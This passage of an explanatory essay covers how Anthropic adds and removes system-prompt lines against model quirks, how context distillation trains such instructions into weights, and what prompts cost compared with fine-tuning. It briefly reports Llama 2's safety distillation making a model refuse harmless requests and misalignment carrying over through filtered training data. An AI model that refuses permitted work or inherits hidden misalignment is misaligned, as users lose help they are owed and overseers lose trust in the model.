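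Along with the ban, Sonnet 4.5's prompt dropped two related instructions from Opus 4.1's prompt: to evaluate ideas critically instead of automatically praising them, and to give honest feedback that a person might not want to hear. It also lacks several long passages about consciousness and role play, and its new layout has labelled sections. Anthropic had clearly rewritten the whole prompt. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 flattered users less, which would have made all three instructions unnecessary, or perhaps Anthropic mainly wanted a shorter prompt.

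Opus 4.1's prompt kept the ban after Sonnet 4.5's had dropped it, which suggests that whether the ban was needed depended on the model. Anthropic might instead have left the older prompt alone, but it does sometimes edit prompts for models already in use. Willison (2025) quotes a line about rude users from Opus 4.5's prompt that Anthropic also added to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

### "Genuinely" and "honestly"

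The system prompt for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The prompt for Opus 4.7 in April did not include that instruction. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) presumed that the new model "no longer misbehaves in the same way".

The instruction later came back. It is in the first entry (July 24) of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), with an added explanation that such words "come off as disingenuous". Fable 5 did not have the instruction, but Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found it in the prompt for Fable 5.1, published in September.

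If Willison was right about Opus 4.7, the habit returned in a later model, which is plausible because new models do not automatically inherit a correction. Otherwise, Opus 4.7 may have had the habit all along, and Anthropic may have removed the line too early. Counts of "honestly" in each model's replies would show which happened, but Anthropic has not published any.

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, thought the habit was either hard to train out or reported too late. He suggested checking whether the instruction was still in the next generation's prompt. Opus 5's prompt still contained it on November 9, more than three months after the model's release, as expected if the developer has not changed the weights.

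Between July 24 and October 30, Anthropic also added a paragraph to Opus 5's prompt against mannered writing, including asides between em dashes and stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat". The model kept its name, so Anthropic probably changed the prompt without retraining the model. "Honest caveat" is similar to "honestly". The model may have replaced one with the other, as Askell had expected it to do with affirmations, or Anthropic may have only just noticed a second habit that the model had from the start.

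### The name of the president

The statement that Donald Trump is president supplies missing knowledge instead of correcting a style. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its developer does not consider its knowledge reliable. According to Breunig, Claude 3.7's was October 2024, before that year's election. Its training text had also taught it to reject Trump's false claim that he had won in 2020. Willison explains that this combination made Claude deny that Trump was president when the statement was absent.

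A later cutoff did not immediately make the line unnecessary. Claude 4's cutoff was the end of January 2025, a few days after the inauguration, and Opus 4.6's was the end of May 2025, yet the prompts for both included it. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training text contains relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff. Opus 4.7 has a cutoff of January 2026, and its prompt did not include the line.

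This is the clearest of the four cases because Anthropic published new prompts for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 on the same day, November 9, 2026. The prompt in *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) still names the president, but the prompt for Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026, does not. A general change in how Anthropic writes prompts would probably have affected both, so the difference more likely comes from the models.

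Training replaced the instruction here only because Anthropic trained the newer models on more recent text, so it did not need to design a correction. This kind of fix lasts only until the next change of president, after which Claude models trained on older text will need a similar instruction again.

### Other reasons to delete a line

Sometimes an instruction becomes harmful because a new model follows it too closely. Fable 5's prompt had an instruction to make one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Fable 5.1's prompt replaced this with advice to use as many as needed and no more. Breunig suggests that the model may have followed the numbers too literally. Similarly, Mike Taylor, a reviewer he cites, got terrible results when he gave Fable a set of instructions for making slides, and much better ones after he deleted a good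 part of the instructions.

A rule can also worsen the behavior it was meant to improve. Claude's prompts had long discouraged bullet points, and Breunig thinks this is part of why Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing terse points into dense paragraphs. Anthropic relaxed the rule for Fable 5.1 and added a reason for avoiding formatting in personal conversations.

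Some deleted lines may only have moved to unpublished instructions. Fable 5's prompt included guidance on when to use a tool for ending abusive conversations, but Fable 5.1's published prompt does not mention the tool. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules and said they came from a separate block of instructions that Anthropic does not publish. Models can be wrong about their own prompts, though, and Anthropic could instead have trained the rules into the weights, which outsiders cannot determine from the published prompts.

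A few deletions have no public explanation. Fable 5's prompt told the model not to thank people merely for reaching out and not to encourage them to keep talking. Those rules were gone in Fable 5.1. Breunig's best guess was that the rules had made conversations end abruptly, and his worst-case guess was that they had made people use Claude less.

Because of these other possibilities, a deletion is only moderate evidence of a trained fix. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all patched habits disappear in the next model, and that Anthropic deletes 80% of the lines that are no longer needed and 40% of the rest. Out of 100 lines, it deletes 40 of the first kind and 20 of the second. A deleted line then has a two-thirds chance of reflecting a habit that is gone, up from one half. The strength of the evidence depends on how often Anthropic deletes lines for other reasons.

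Outsiders could get better evidence by sending the same 1,000 requests to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 through the API, without a system prompt, and counting how often each wrote "genuinely". A much lower rate in the newer model would show that its weights had changed to make the word less common, but not whether Anthropic had aimed for this. Similar rates would suggest that Anthropic had deleted the line for another reason.

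### How context distillation works

Some of Claude's behaviour still depends on the system prompt, even in recent models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, responded worse than their predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic reported that updates to the app's system prompt had largely fixed this. In tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt.

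Context distillation would train the instruction's benefit into the model's weights, so companies that use the API would get it too. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher receives the instruction.

1. The developer collects requests like those that users send, including some to which the instruction does not apply.
2. The teacher answers each request with the instruction in its prompt. The developer saves the replies and, for each token, the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible next tokens.
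3. The developer removes the instruction from the saved conversations.
4. A copy of the model, the student, processes the same requests and replies without the instruction. Training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the teacher's.

Write θ₀ for the original weights, which stay fixed in the teacher, and θ for the student's. At each token of a saved reply, the loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

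KL(teacher, student) = Σ P(w | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ₀) × log [P(w | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ₀) / P(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Only the teacher receives the instruction s. Training minimises the total over all tokens and replies, and the loss reaches zero when the student gives the same probabilities without the instruction as the teacher gives with it.

Take a model that can open its replies with only two words, "Certainly" and "Here". Without the instruction it chooses "Certainly" 25% of the time, and with it 2%. Using natural logarithms, the loss at the start of training is

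0.02 × log(0.02/0.25) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.75) = −0.051 + 0.262 = 0.212 (after rounding)

As in the earlier training example, one adjustable number z determines the student's probability of "Certainly". The gradient of the loss with respect to z is the student's probability minus the teacher's, or 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. With a learning rate of 1, one step lowers z by 0.23.

| | "Certainly" | "Here" | Loss |
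|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the instruction | 2% | 98% | |
| Student before training | 25% | 75% | 0.212 |
| Student after one step | 20.9% | 79.1% | 0.163 |
| Student when training has finished | 2% | 98% | 0 |

The student stops changing when it reaches 2%, because the gradient is then zero. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies that never contain "Certainly" instead keeps lowering the rate, ever more slowly. Distillation trains the student to match the rate the instruction produces, so a developer who is happy with the occasional "Certainly" can keep it.

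A developer can also save only the replies and use them for ordinary SFT. On average this pushes the student in the same direction, but with more random variation. Only about one saved reply in 50 would open with "Certainly", so a small set might contain none, whereas the teacher's probabilities give the 2% figure from a single request.

### Where the method comes from

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present. The researchers' prompt contained 14 example conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant behaved helpfully, honestly and harmlessly. It was much longer than a one-line instruction and took up a large part of the text that the models could process at once. The researchers distilled it into models of up to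 52 billion weights. They saved only the prompted model's 50 most probable tokens at each position because the full vocabulary had around 50,000. The distilled models performed about as well as the prompted ones on the researchers' tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Training a model on the text of the instruction would instead teach it to write that text. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. A user who asked for its system prompt kept receiving a long description of Claude's intended character, and ten repeated attempts produced the same text except for one missing parenthesis. Willison, who waited for confirmation before reporting it, says Anthropic had apparently used the document in training and had not put it in the prompt. Context distillation trains the student on replies to users, so it does not specifically train the student to reproduce the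 instruction's wording.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) showed that the method works for more than style. In the paper's version, the teacher could receive instructions and write out its reasoning before answering, while the student learned to give the final answer directly. The student learned to add eight-digit numbers this way without writing down the steps. On a task of turning questions into database queries, distilling worked examples from the prompt did 9% better than training on the same examples directly.

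They overwrote an instruction they had distilled into a model by distilling a new one, so a developer could in principle revise a trained-in rule as Anthropic revises its prompts. By distilling several times, they also taught the model more examples than would fit in its input at once. A developer with fifty prompt patches could distil them in groups instead of asking the model to follow all fifty together.

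### Learning from the student's own replies

In the original method, the student trains only on replies that the teacher has written. If a developer distils the instruction against goblins, those replies contain almost no goblins, so the student rarely sees what to do after mentioning one. In a real conversation it will sometimes mention one anyway, and then it has to continue from a kind of text that its training did not cover.

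In newer versions, called on-policy training, the student writes the replies. The teacher, which has the instruction in its prompt, gives the probability it would have assigned to each token in the student's reply. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the advantage over ordinary RL, which gives a whole reply one score. Scoring every token lets the training identify exactly where the student went wrong.

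These methods usually reverse the KL divergence, averaging log(student/teacher) over the student's probabilities. In the example with two words, this gives

0.25 × log(0.25/0.02) + 0.75 × log(0.75/0.98) = 0.631 − 0.201 = 0.431 (after rounding)

The reversed loss is about twice the original one because it heavily penalises text that the student often writes and the teacher rarely would, such as a quirk. But it penalises the student less for leaving out some of the teacher's less common replies, so the student's writing may become less varied.

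Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, and one of their applications was distilling system prompts. The prompts had been optimised for particular tasks, so the aim was to raise accuracy, not to change style. Their method was more accurate than the baselines and better preserved abilities outside the training tasks.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their teacher was the model itself with an expert's example answer in its prompt. The student learned new tasks better than with SFT on the expert answers, and it forgot much less. This fits the earlier finding that forgetting depends on how far a model's replies move from the original's, because a teacher with the same weights and one extra piece of text still writes much like the original model.

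These studies make on-policy distillation a promising way to replace a corrective instruction in the prompt. But none of them removed a verbal habit from a commercial chatbot, so the size of the benefit for a habit like saying "honestly" is unknown.

### What carries over

The student learns the instruction's effect on the requests used in training. According to Dherin and colleagues' formula, an instruction's effect differs from token to token, so a single stored change to the weights can only approximate it and will fit common cases best. If the training requests include no fairy tales, the student may avoid goblins in fairy tales, even though the teacher, whose instruction makes an exception for relevant creatures, would have included them.

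A tester can measure how much of the instruction's effect has carried over. Suppose the original model opens with "Certainly" 25% of the time without the instruction and 2% with it, and the distilled model does so 5% of the time without it. Distillation has then reproduced 20 of the 23 percentage points, or 87% of the effect. The tester should repeat this for late replies in long conversations, where the instruction's effect may have weakened. If the developer generates the late replies used for training with the instruction at the beginning of the conversation, the distilled model will learn the weakened effect. Placing the instruction near the end of the original model's input would give the distilled model better replies to learn from.

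Distillation suits a correction that everybody wants, because the trained behaviour reaches every product. It is less suitable for a preference specific to one product, such as Anthropic's rule about bullet points in personal chats. A company that generates technical manuals would get the same preference and have to write an instruction against it.

Instructions that state short-lived facts are poor candidates for replacement with training and belong in the prompt. For example, Anthropic's prompts contain a placeholder that the software replaces with the current date, which fixed weights can't supply. The president's name changes less often, but a model trained to state it confidently would keep giving the old name after a new president takes office.

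Distillation also makes a correction harder to inspect. Anyone can read Claude's instruction about the word "honestly" and argue with it, as Willison and Breunig do. If Anthropic distilled the instruction into the model and deleted it from the prompt, readers of the published prompt could see only that the instruction was gone.

### Training in the instruction's faults

The student model learns to copy every effect the instruction has on the teacher, including side effects. If Anthropic had distilled the length limit from Claude Code's prompt, training would also have pushed the model toward the lower coding score, and deleting a line from the prompt would not have reversed the drop.

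According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta put safety instructions, such as a statement that the model was a responsible assistant, in front of risky requests when it built its Llama 2 chatbots. It then trained the model on the resulting replies without the instructions. The replies became safer. But when the original answer was already good, the instruction could make it vaguer and fill it with generic warnings. Using the method on harmless requests also led the model to refuse more of them.

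The researchers therefore limited the method to risky requests. For each request, a separate model scored the safety of two answers, one written with the instruction and one without. The researchers kept the answer written with the instruction for training only if it scored higher. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related OpenAI method that also filters answers. A model writes its reasoning and answer with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, and another model grades the results against the policy. Only the better results become training examples, with the policy text removed from the prompt.

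A filter catches only the faults its scores measure. Training on the misaligned number sequences described earlier was in effect context distillation, and it could pass on the misalignment even after researchers filtered the numbers. The goblins may have spread in a similar way, if OpenAI reused replies written under the Nerdy prompt but left out the prompt. Inoculation prompting does the reverse by including an instruction during training that was absent when the model wrote the replies.

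A developer who plans to distil a prompt patch should therefore first test it on the same wide range of conversations used to test a new model. While the patch is still text, the developer can correct each fault by editing a sentence and see the effect in the next reply.

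## What each fix costs

A developer can edit a hidden instruction cheaply, but its text adds to the cost of every reply. Fine-tuning costs more at the start and then usually adds little or nothing per reply. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many replies the model writes before the developer replaces it.

An instruction takes staff time to write and test. After that, the developer pays for its tokens on every call to the model, including each new message in a conversation, because the system prompt is sent every time. The instruction also slightly delays the reply and takes up space in the context window that the conversation could use.

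To fine-tune a model, the developer has to collect example replies. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The developer also has to pay for the computation and test the whole model, because side effects can appear on any subject. A careful developer then releases the new model to a few users before everyone else.

### The break-even point

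Suppose an instruction of k tokens costs W to write and test, and the price per input token is p. After n calls it has cost W + n × k × p. If training costs T and adds nothing per call, the two fixes have cost the same when

calls needed = (cost of training − cost of writing the instruction) / (added tokens × price per token)

The computation is usually a small part of T. Three passes over 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each come to 1.5 million training tokens. OpenAI charges $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1, so this would cost $37.50. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it in a prompt, so this training takes about as much computation as reading 4.5 million prompt tokens. A 500-token instruction adds that many tokens in only 9,000 calls.

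Most of the cost is labor. The examples below use invented figures and assume that a company spends $12,000 on fine-tuning, including data preparation and testing, instead of $2,000 on a hidden instruction. The company then needs to recover the $10,000 difference.

### How caching changes the price

The vectors a model computes for each token depend only on the text up to that point, so an unchanged system prompt produces the same vectors in every conversation that starts with it. Prompt caching stores these vectors so the model can skip recomputing them in later calls. The saved part has to match from the beginning, so if a developer edits a line near the top of the prompt, or puts the user's name there, the model has to process everything after it again.

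According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, caching text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and caching it for an hour costs twice the ordinary price. Reading the cached text in a later call costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. On Opus 5.5, using the text in n calls within five minutes costs 1.25 + 0.05 × (n − 1) times the ordinary price of processing it once. Two calls cost 1.30 times that price with caching and 2 times without it, so caching saves money from the second call.

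Google also charges for storage time in its Gemini API. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the charge is $0.50 per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026, so storing a 500-token instruction for a month costs about 18 cents.

### A company with a million calls a month

A 500-token instruction adds 500 million input tokens to a million calls. The table uses November 2026 list prices from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The price for Gemini 4 Argon applies from December 1, when a half-price promotion ends. The first figure in each cell is without caching, and the second is with it.

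| Model | Price per million input tokens | Monthly cost of the instruction | Months to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.01 | $50 / $5 | 200 / 2,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $0.10 | $1,000 / $50 | 10 / 200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $0.20 | $2,000 / $100 | 5 / 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $0.20 | $4,000 / $100 | 2.5 / 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 | $4,000 / $200 | 2.5 / 50 |

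Without caching, fine-tuning GPT-6.2 Sol becomes cheaper than a hidden instruction after $10,000 / (500 × $0.000002), or 10 million calls. With caching, it takes 200 million calls, which the company would need more than 16 years to make. No company will use the same model for that long, so caching makes the hidden instruction cheaper for most of these models.

The cached figures leave out the cost of storing the instruction. If calls come at an even rate, one arrives every 2.6 seconds, so almost all of them can use the stored copy. Storing the instruction again every five minutes would add about $10 a month on Sonnet 5.5.

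At these prices, the instruction's effect on the length of replies can matter more than its own length. Output tokens on Sonnet 5.5 cost $10 per million, so the cached instruction costs as much per call as five output tokens. A shorter instruction could save more than it costs. Suppose a 40-token line reduces the share of replies containing "Certainly!" from 25% to 2%, and each "Certainly!" takes two tokens. The line saves an average of 0.46 output tokens per reply and costs the same as 0.4 output tokens.

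Training saves more when it replaces a large part of the prompt. OpenAI says the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and cut the number of tokens in its prompts by 80%. This lowered cost and delay enough for Indeed to go from fewer than one million messages a month to roughly 20 million. On GPT-6.2 Sol, caching alone lowers the price of repeated text by 95%. A company that did the same as Indeed today would therefore save much less on the parts of its prompt that never change.

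### Which models customers can fine-tune

The table's last column is hypothetical for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2. It is closing its entire fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers won't be able to start new training from January 6, 2027. The November price list gives training prices only for GPT-4.1, at $25 per million tokens, and GPT-4.1 mini, at $5 per million. The September list also included o4-mini, at $100 per hour of training.

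OpenAI will shut down both GPT-4.1 models on January 14, 2027, along with every version customers have fine-tuned from them. A customer who trains one just before the deadline for fine-tuning will be able to use it for little more than a week.

Anthropic's table of model prices covers input, output and caching but has no column for training.

Google still offers fine-tuning on a fairly recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, customers can apply reinforcement learning to a model they have already trained with supervised fine-tuning. In August 2026, Google Cloud charged $3 per million training tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash and $1 for 2.0 Flash-Lite. Those models are much older, so their prices are only a rough guide to the cost of training 3.5 Flash. The bill depends on the number of tokens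 in the examples multiplied by the number of passes through them, according to *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*.

Customers can also train models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data.

A fine-tuned model can also cost more to use. Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base model's price for a tuned model, unless the customer uses its global service, where the price is the same. If e is the extra charge per call, the formula becomes

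calls needed = (cost of training − cost of writing the instruction) / (added tokens × price per token − e)

Suppose each call to Gemini 3.5 Flash has 300 output tokens and 1,000 input tokens, not counting a 500-token hidden instruction. At the regional prices of $1.65 per million input tokens and $9.90 per million output tokens, a million calls cost $4,620 without the instruction. Using a tuned model would add a surcharge of $2,310, while the instruction would add only $825 without caching, so fine-tuning would never break even.

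On the global service, the tuned model saves $750 a month without caching, and the company recovers its $10,000 in just over 13 months. But Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives a retirement date of May 19, 2027, "or later", so a company that trained the model in November 2026 can count on only six months of use.

Customers have already run into this problem. One had a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live service and was planning to move to Gemini 3. In a post on Google's developer forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, the customer asked roughly when Google would support it. An instruction would have been easy to copy to the new model, but Google did not yet offer supervised fine-tuning on any Gemini 3 model and had scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro's shutdown for June 2026.

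### A developer with a billion replies a day

A model's own developer can always fine-tune it, and works on a much larger scale. If the developer adds a 40-token instruction to the prompt for each of a billion replies a day, the model has to process 40 billion extra tokens daily. At $2 per million tokens, that costs $80,000 a day. With caching, at $0.10 per million, it costs $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year.

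These are list prices, which can include profit and a share of research costs. The developer's own cost per token is not public. If it were a quarter of the list price, the cached line would cost the developer $1,000 a day.

Suppose that correcting a quirk in a separate training run, testing the model and releasing it gradually costs $1 million more than adding a line to the hidden instructions.

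| What the developer pays per token | Cost of the line per day | Days to recover $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| List price, no caching | $80,000 | 12.5 |
| List price, with caching | $4,000 | 250 |
| A quarter of the list price, with caching | $1,000 | 1,000 |

A separate training run is hard to justify on cost alone if the developer will replace the model in less than 250 days. Adding the correction to the next model's training is much cheaper because the developer must train and test that model anyway. If the extra examples cost $50,000, the developer recovers the money in 50 days even in the cheapest of the three cases. It therefore makes sense to use an instruction first and correct the training later, as Anthropic did with "Certainly".

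### How instructions accumulate

A one-line instruction adds few tokens to a system prompt, but system prompts can become very long. In May 2025, Breunig put Claude 4's full prompt at about 23,000 tokens, or more than 11% of the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it could process at once).

Most of that length did not come from correcting quirks. Breunig had found that nearly 80% of the similar prompt for Claude 3.7 concerned tools, such as web search. That prompt had 16,739 words, compared with 2,218 in OpenAI's prompt for its o4-mini model in ChatGPT.

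The same 23,000 tokens would cost 9.2 cents per call at Claude Opus 5.5's list price, or less than half a cent with caching. They would take up only 2.3% of its context window, which now holds a million tokens. Caching makes a long prompt cheaper, but the prompt takes up just as much space, and the model still has to follow all of the instructions.

A hidden instruction can also make a prompt long enough to move the request into a higher price band. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards this threshold. Adding a 500-token instruction to a prompt of 99,800 tokens would raise the price of the whole request about fivefold.

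### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the harm a quirk does while the developer prepares a training fix. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's system prompt within hours, whereas a new training run can take weeks. Suppose a quirk appears in 1% of a billion daily replies and an instruction reduces this to 0.1%, preventing 9 million bad replies a day. At $4,000 a day, the instruction is worth using if each bad reply does more than about a twentieth of a cent of harm. An irrelevant mention of a goblin might do less harm than that, but encouraging someone to make an impulsive decision could do far more.

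Both fixes also need new tests when the model changes. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) notes that programmers can rerun ordinary software tests for free, while every test of a prompt costs money. The cost grows with the number of test cases, replies per case and model calls per reply, but it is modest for short chats. If each call has 1,500 input tokens and 400 output tokens, 3,000 replies from Sonnet 5.5 cost $21 at list price, and reading them will probably cost more.

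Testing a coding agent is more expensive. An example one-hour coding session in Anthropic's price list costs $0.58. Detecting a drop from 70% to 67% takes about 1,900 sessions per version of the prompt, which would cost $1,102 at that price. Testing a fifty-line prompt with each line removed in turn, plus the full prompt, would cost about $56,000. The developer would have to repeat these tests for every new model.

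Dingler argues that developers facing such bills are tempted to skip the tests and build up "prompt debt", which includes instructions that nobody owns, tests or remembers the reason for. He illustrates the danger with a sample report on a prompt for sorting support requests. Across 114 cases, agreement with the company's rules falls from 97.4% to 91.2% after a change of model, with the same prompt. The cost of a prompt can change too. Anthropic counts the definition of one text-editing tool as 745 tokens on Claude 4.6 and earlier models but 974 on later ones, an increase of 31%.

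The harm from a bad fix can far exceed the cost of its tokens. Dingler recounts that in May 2025 an unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. In response, xAI promised to publish its prompts and review every change. Less visible faults can also be expensive. If a fix makes an extra 3% of a company's million monthly tasks fail, and each failure costs 10 cents, the company loses $3,000 a month, which is 60 times the $50 it pays for a cached instruction on Sonnet 5.5.

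Releasing the fix to 1% of users first would limit the loss to about $7 in the first week. Those users would make about 2,300 calls, enough for the company to notice the success rate falling from 70% to 67% if it can tell which tasks failed.
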